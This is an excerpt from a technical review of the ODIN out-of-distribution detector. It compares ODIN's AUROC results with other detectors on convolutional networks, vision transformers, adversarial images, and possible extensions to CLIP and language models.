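| | Far | 90.1 | 90.8 | 91.7 | ASH, 93.9 |
| ImageNet-1K | Near | 76.0 | 77.1 | 74.8 | ASH, 78.2 |
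| | Far | 85.2 | 87.6 | 89.5 | ASH, 95.7 |

ODIN did worse than the softmax baseline on near outliers for all four datasets, trailing by 0.4 points on CIFAR-100 and 5.2 points on CIFAR-10. On far outliers, ODIN beat the baseline on three of the four datasets, and its largest gain was 4.2 points on ImageNet-1K. These results fit the earlier tests on held-out classes and on DomainNet, where ODIN was better at detecting a change of style than a new kind of object.

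The calibrated temperature improved on the baseline in all eight rows, by at most 2.3 points, and beat ODIN on near outliers every time. It needs labelled familiar images but no outliers or gradient, so it is an easier and safer improvement than ODIN for someone who expects outliers similar to the training data.

ODIN improves on the plain baseline for far ImageNet outliers, but the energy score does equally well with only one forward pass. Zhang and colleagues report an AUROC of 89.5% for both methods. ASH did much better on these outliers, but on CIFAR-10 its AUROC was 75.3% for near outliers and 78.5% for far ones, well below the plain baseline.

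### Why ODIN falls below the baseline

With many classes, a very high temperature can hide the best sign that an object is new. Suppose that for a familiar object, an ImageNet classifier's top logit is 8 above the second and 15 above each of the other 998. For an unfamiliar breed of dog, two known breeds might tie for the top logit, with the other 998 still 15 below.

| | Top-two gap | Softmax score at T = 1 | U1 |
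|---|---|---|---|
| Known breed | 8 | 0.999 | 14.993 |
| Unfamiliar breed | 0 | 0.500 | 14.985 |

The ordinary softmax score falls by half, but U1 barely changes because it averages the gaps between the largest logit and the 999 others, and the top-two gap is only one of these. A slight difference in the other gaps could reverse the order. Far outliers are less likely to pose this problem because their largest logit often stands out less from all the others.

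ODIN lost most on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, so the number of classes can't fully explain its losses. Perturbation is the more likely cause there, because temperature alone can't easily explain ODIN's AUROCs of 82.9% on near outliers and 88.0% on far ones. Without perturbation, a temperature of 1 gives the baseline, which had 88.0% and 90.7%. A very high temperature ranks images by how far the largest logit exceeds the mean logit, and the largest logit alone had 87.5% and 91.1%. Subtracting the mean should do little harm, since outliers tended to have a higher mean than familiar images on the CIFAR-10 network that Liang, Hou and colleagues measured.

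The results of Tajwar and colleagues support the same conclusion. ODIN without perturbation beat the baseline on at least three of their five pairs with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data. Their networks and outliers were partly different, so this isn't a direct test, but it is another reason to leave out the perturbation on such networks.

Tuning should have prevented most of ODIN's loss on CIFAR-10, because the tuning images came from the same collection as one of the two near test sets. ODIN with a temperature of 1 and ε = 0 is the same as the baseline, so a search that included this combination could always have chosen the baseline. The actual search probably didn't include it. The combination is worth adding when tuning ODIN, since testing it takes almost no extra compute and makes a large loss much less likely.

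### Vision transformers

The networks so far are convolutional, meaning they build up a representation of an image from small neighbouring regions. A vision transformer divides the image into patches and lets the representation of each patch draw on the others. In *TriScore*, Gursoy and Mansard (2026) tested 15 existing detectors, including ODIN, on two convolutional networks and two transformers trained on ImageNet. They used the same near and far outliers as Zhang and colleagues.

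The table shows their AUROCs, in per cent, averaged over the collections in each group. It includes two of the strongest recent detectors, GEN and CADRef. GEN measures how evenly the network spreads its probabilities over the classes. CADRef measures how an image's features differ from those typical of its predicted class, and needs training data to set up.

| Network | Outliers | Baseline | ODIN | GEN | CADRef |
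|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Near | 76.0 | 74.8 | 76.9 | 79.7 |
| | Far | 85.2 | 89.5 | 89.8 | 96.3 |
| RegNet | Near | 82.6 | 85.7 | 89.2 | 83.6 |
| | Far | 91.7 | 93.1 | 96.5 | 96.3 |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | Near | 73.5 | 64.3 | 76.3 | 78.1 |
| | Far | 86.0 | 76.1 | 91.3 | 92.3 |
| Swin-T (transformer) | Near | 76.8 | 68.1 | 79.0 | 78.2 |
| | Far | 86.3 | 73.3 | 91.0 | 92.5 |

On RegNet, ODIN beat the baseline even on near outliers, so its weakness there is common but not universal. On the transformers, it was 9 to 13 points worse than the baseline in every row. The largest loss was on OpenImage-O with Swin-T, where AUROC fell from 85.8% to 68.9%.

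The two transformers that Zhang and colleagues tested classified about 81% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 76% for ResNet-50, so poor classification can't explain why ODIN did worse on transformers. Because ASH also did much worse on them, Zhang and colleagues suspect that researchers have adapted most detectors to convolutional networks.

Other scores that depend on the size of the logits share part of the problem. Averaged over near and far outliers, the energy score had an AUROC of 70.7% on ViT-B/16, close to ODIN's 70.2% and well below the baseline's 79.8%. On Swin-T, however, the energy score had 77.3% and ODIN only 70.7%. GEN, which uses only the output probabilities, had 83.8% on ViT-B/16 and 85.0% on Swin-T, so the outputs contain useful information about outliers that ODIN does not extract.

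The settings may also have been unsuitable for the transformers. Gursoy and Mansard ran the existing detectors without tuning them on outliers. Their ODIN figures for ResNet-50 match those of Zhang and colleagues to within rounding, so the two tests probably used the same settings for that network. If the same temperature and ε were a poor fit for the transformers, tuning could recover some of the loss. Running ODIN again with ε = 0 would show how much of the loss comes from the perturbation.

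ODIN no longer has a clear speed advantage either. In a timing test on CIFAR-10, it took 39.1 seconds, compared with 25.6 for the baseline, 32.5 for CADRef (including setup) and 380.4 for KNN. These times depend on the implementation, but not all of the better detectors are slower than ODIN.

### The effect of training

Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 detectors, including ODIN, on 56 ResNet-50 models and eight out-of-distribution datasets. The models were all trained on ImageNet, but with different methods. Keeping the architecture fixed let the researchers isolate the effect of training, which comparing a ResNet with a transformer doesn't do.

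No detector was best in every test. The type of outlier explained 34% of the variation in AUROC. The combination of detector and trained network explained another 21%, more than either the detector or the network explained on its own. A detector's rank on one network is therefore a poor guide to its rank on another, even if both have the same architecture.

Average detection performance improved with classification accuracy up to about 76%, the accuracy of the standard ResNet-50, and then declined slightly. Some modern training methods discourage extreme outputs, for example by blending pairs of training images. Krumpl and colleagues found that these methods narrow the spread of the largest logits and make familiar images and outliers overlap more. Detectors that use a network's outputs lost more performance than those that use feature distances or statistics.

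ODIN uses the network's outputs and also depends on how they change with the input, so differences in training could be one reason it improved detection so much on the original DenseNet but harmed it on several later ResNets. These differences could also partly explain its failure on transformers.

### Images altered to fool the classifier

Gursoy and Mansard also treated adversarial images as outliers. They used ten standard attacks to make ImageNet classifiers mislabel photographs, then tested whether detectors could tell the altered photographs from the originals. Seven of the attacks could change each pixel by up to 4/255, about 11 times the step of 0.0014 used in most of the original ODIN experiments on CIFAR-10.

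| Network | Baseline AUROC (%) | ODIN AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 59.6 | 47.8 |
| RegNet | 61.4 | 63.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | 58.4 | 55.9 |
| Swin-T | 60.0 | 54.0 |

None of these results is good, but ODIN's result on ResNet-50 was below chance and the lowest of any detector on that network. ODIN had an AUROC of 69.4% against the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step. Its AUROC was only 35.9% against an attack that takes many small steps, so it usually scored those altered images as more in-distribution than ordinary ones.

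Repeated attack steps can raise the logit for a wrong class far above the others. A large gap raises ODIN's in-distribution score, and ODIN's own perturbation then strengthens the wrong prediction further. The energy score and the largest logit also fell below 50% on this attack, so the perturbation is not the only problem. The attacks targeted the classifier, and an attack on ODIN itself could probably do more damage.

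### Other kinds of input

ODIN can run on medical images as easily as on photographs, but the useful input perturbation step may be close to zero, as it was in the dermatology study by Kim and colleagues.

ODIN's input perturbation can also be applied to models that match images with text, such as CLIP, because they take pixels as input. Zhang and colleagues tested CLIP only with the softmax score and the largest logit, not with ODIN. CLIP detected far outliers much better than an ImageNet classifier with the same type of network, but the results on near outliers were mixed. A very high temperature may not be the best choice for CLIP, since LogitGap worked less well with CLIP when its average included the logits of nearly all the classes.

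Input perturbation is more basically difficult with text. A language network first divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each by an identification number. Adding 0.0014 to token number 4,017 gives a number that matches no token, so the network can't use it.

The perturbation step could instead change the embeddings, the lists of numbers the network looks up for each token. Gradients exist for these, but an altered embedding usually matches no token, so no real text could produce the new input. The values of ε used for pixels would also be meaningless, because embeddings have a different scale.

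Text length could also distort the result, because the effect of the perturbation step depends on the sum of the absolute gradient entries. A text of 500 tokens has ten times as many entries as one of 50, so its score could rise by a different amount for reasons unrelated to familiarity. This problem doesn't arise with images of the same size.

Using temperature scaling without input perturbation avoids these difficulties. But temperature makes no difference for a classifier with two classes, such as one that labels reviews as positive or negative. With more classes, it can help or harm detection, as it does for images.

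For a model that predicts the next token, the classes are its whole vocabulary, often tens of thousands of tokens. At a very high temperature, ODIN's score would compare the most likely token's logit with the average logit of all the others, nearly all of which are irrelevant at that point in the sentence. ODIN scores a single prediction per image, but a language model makes one at every position, so a detector would also need a rule for combining these scores into one for the whole text.
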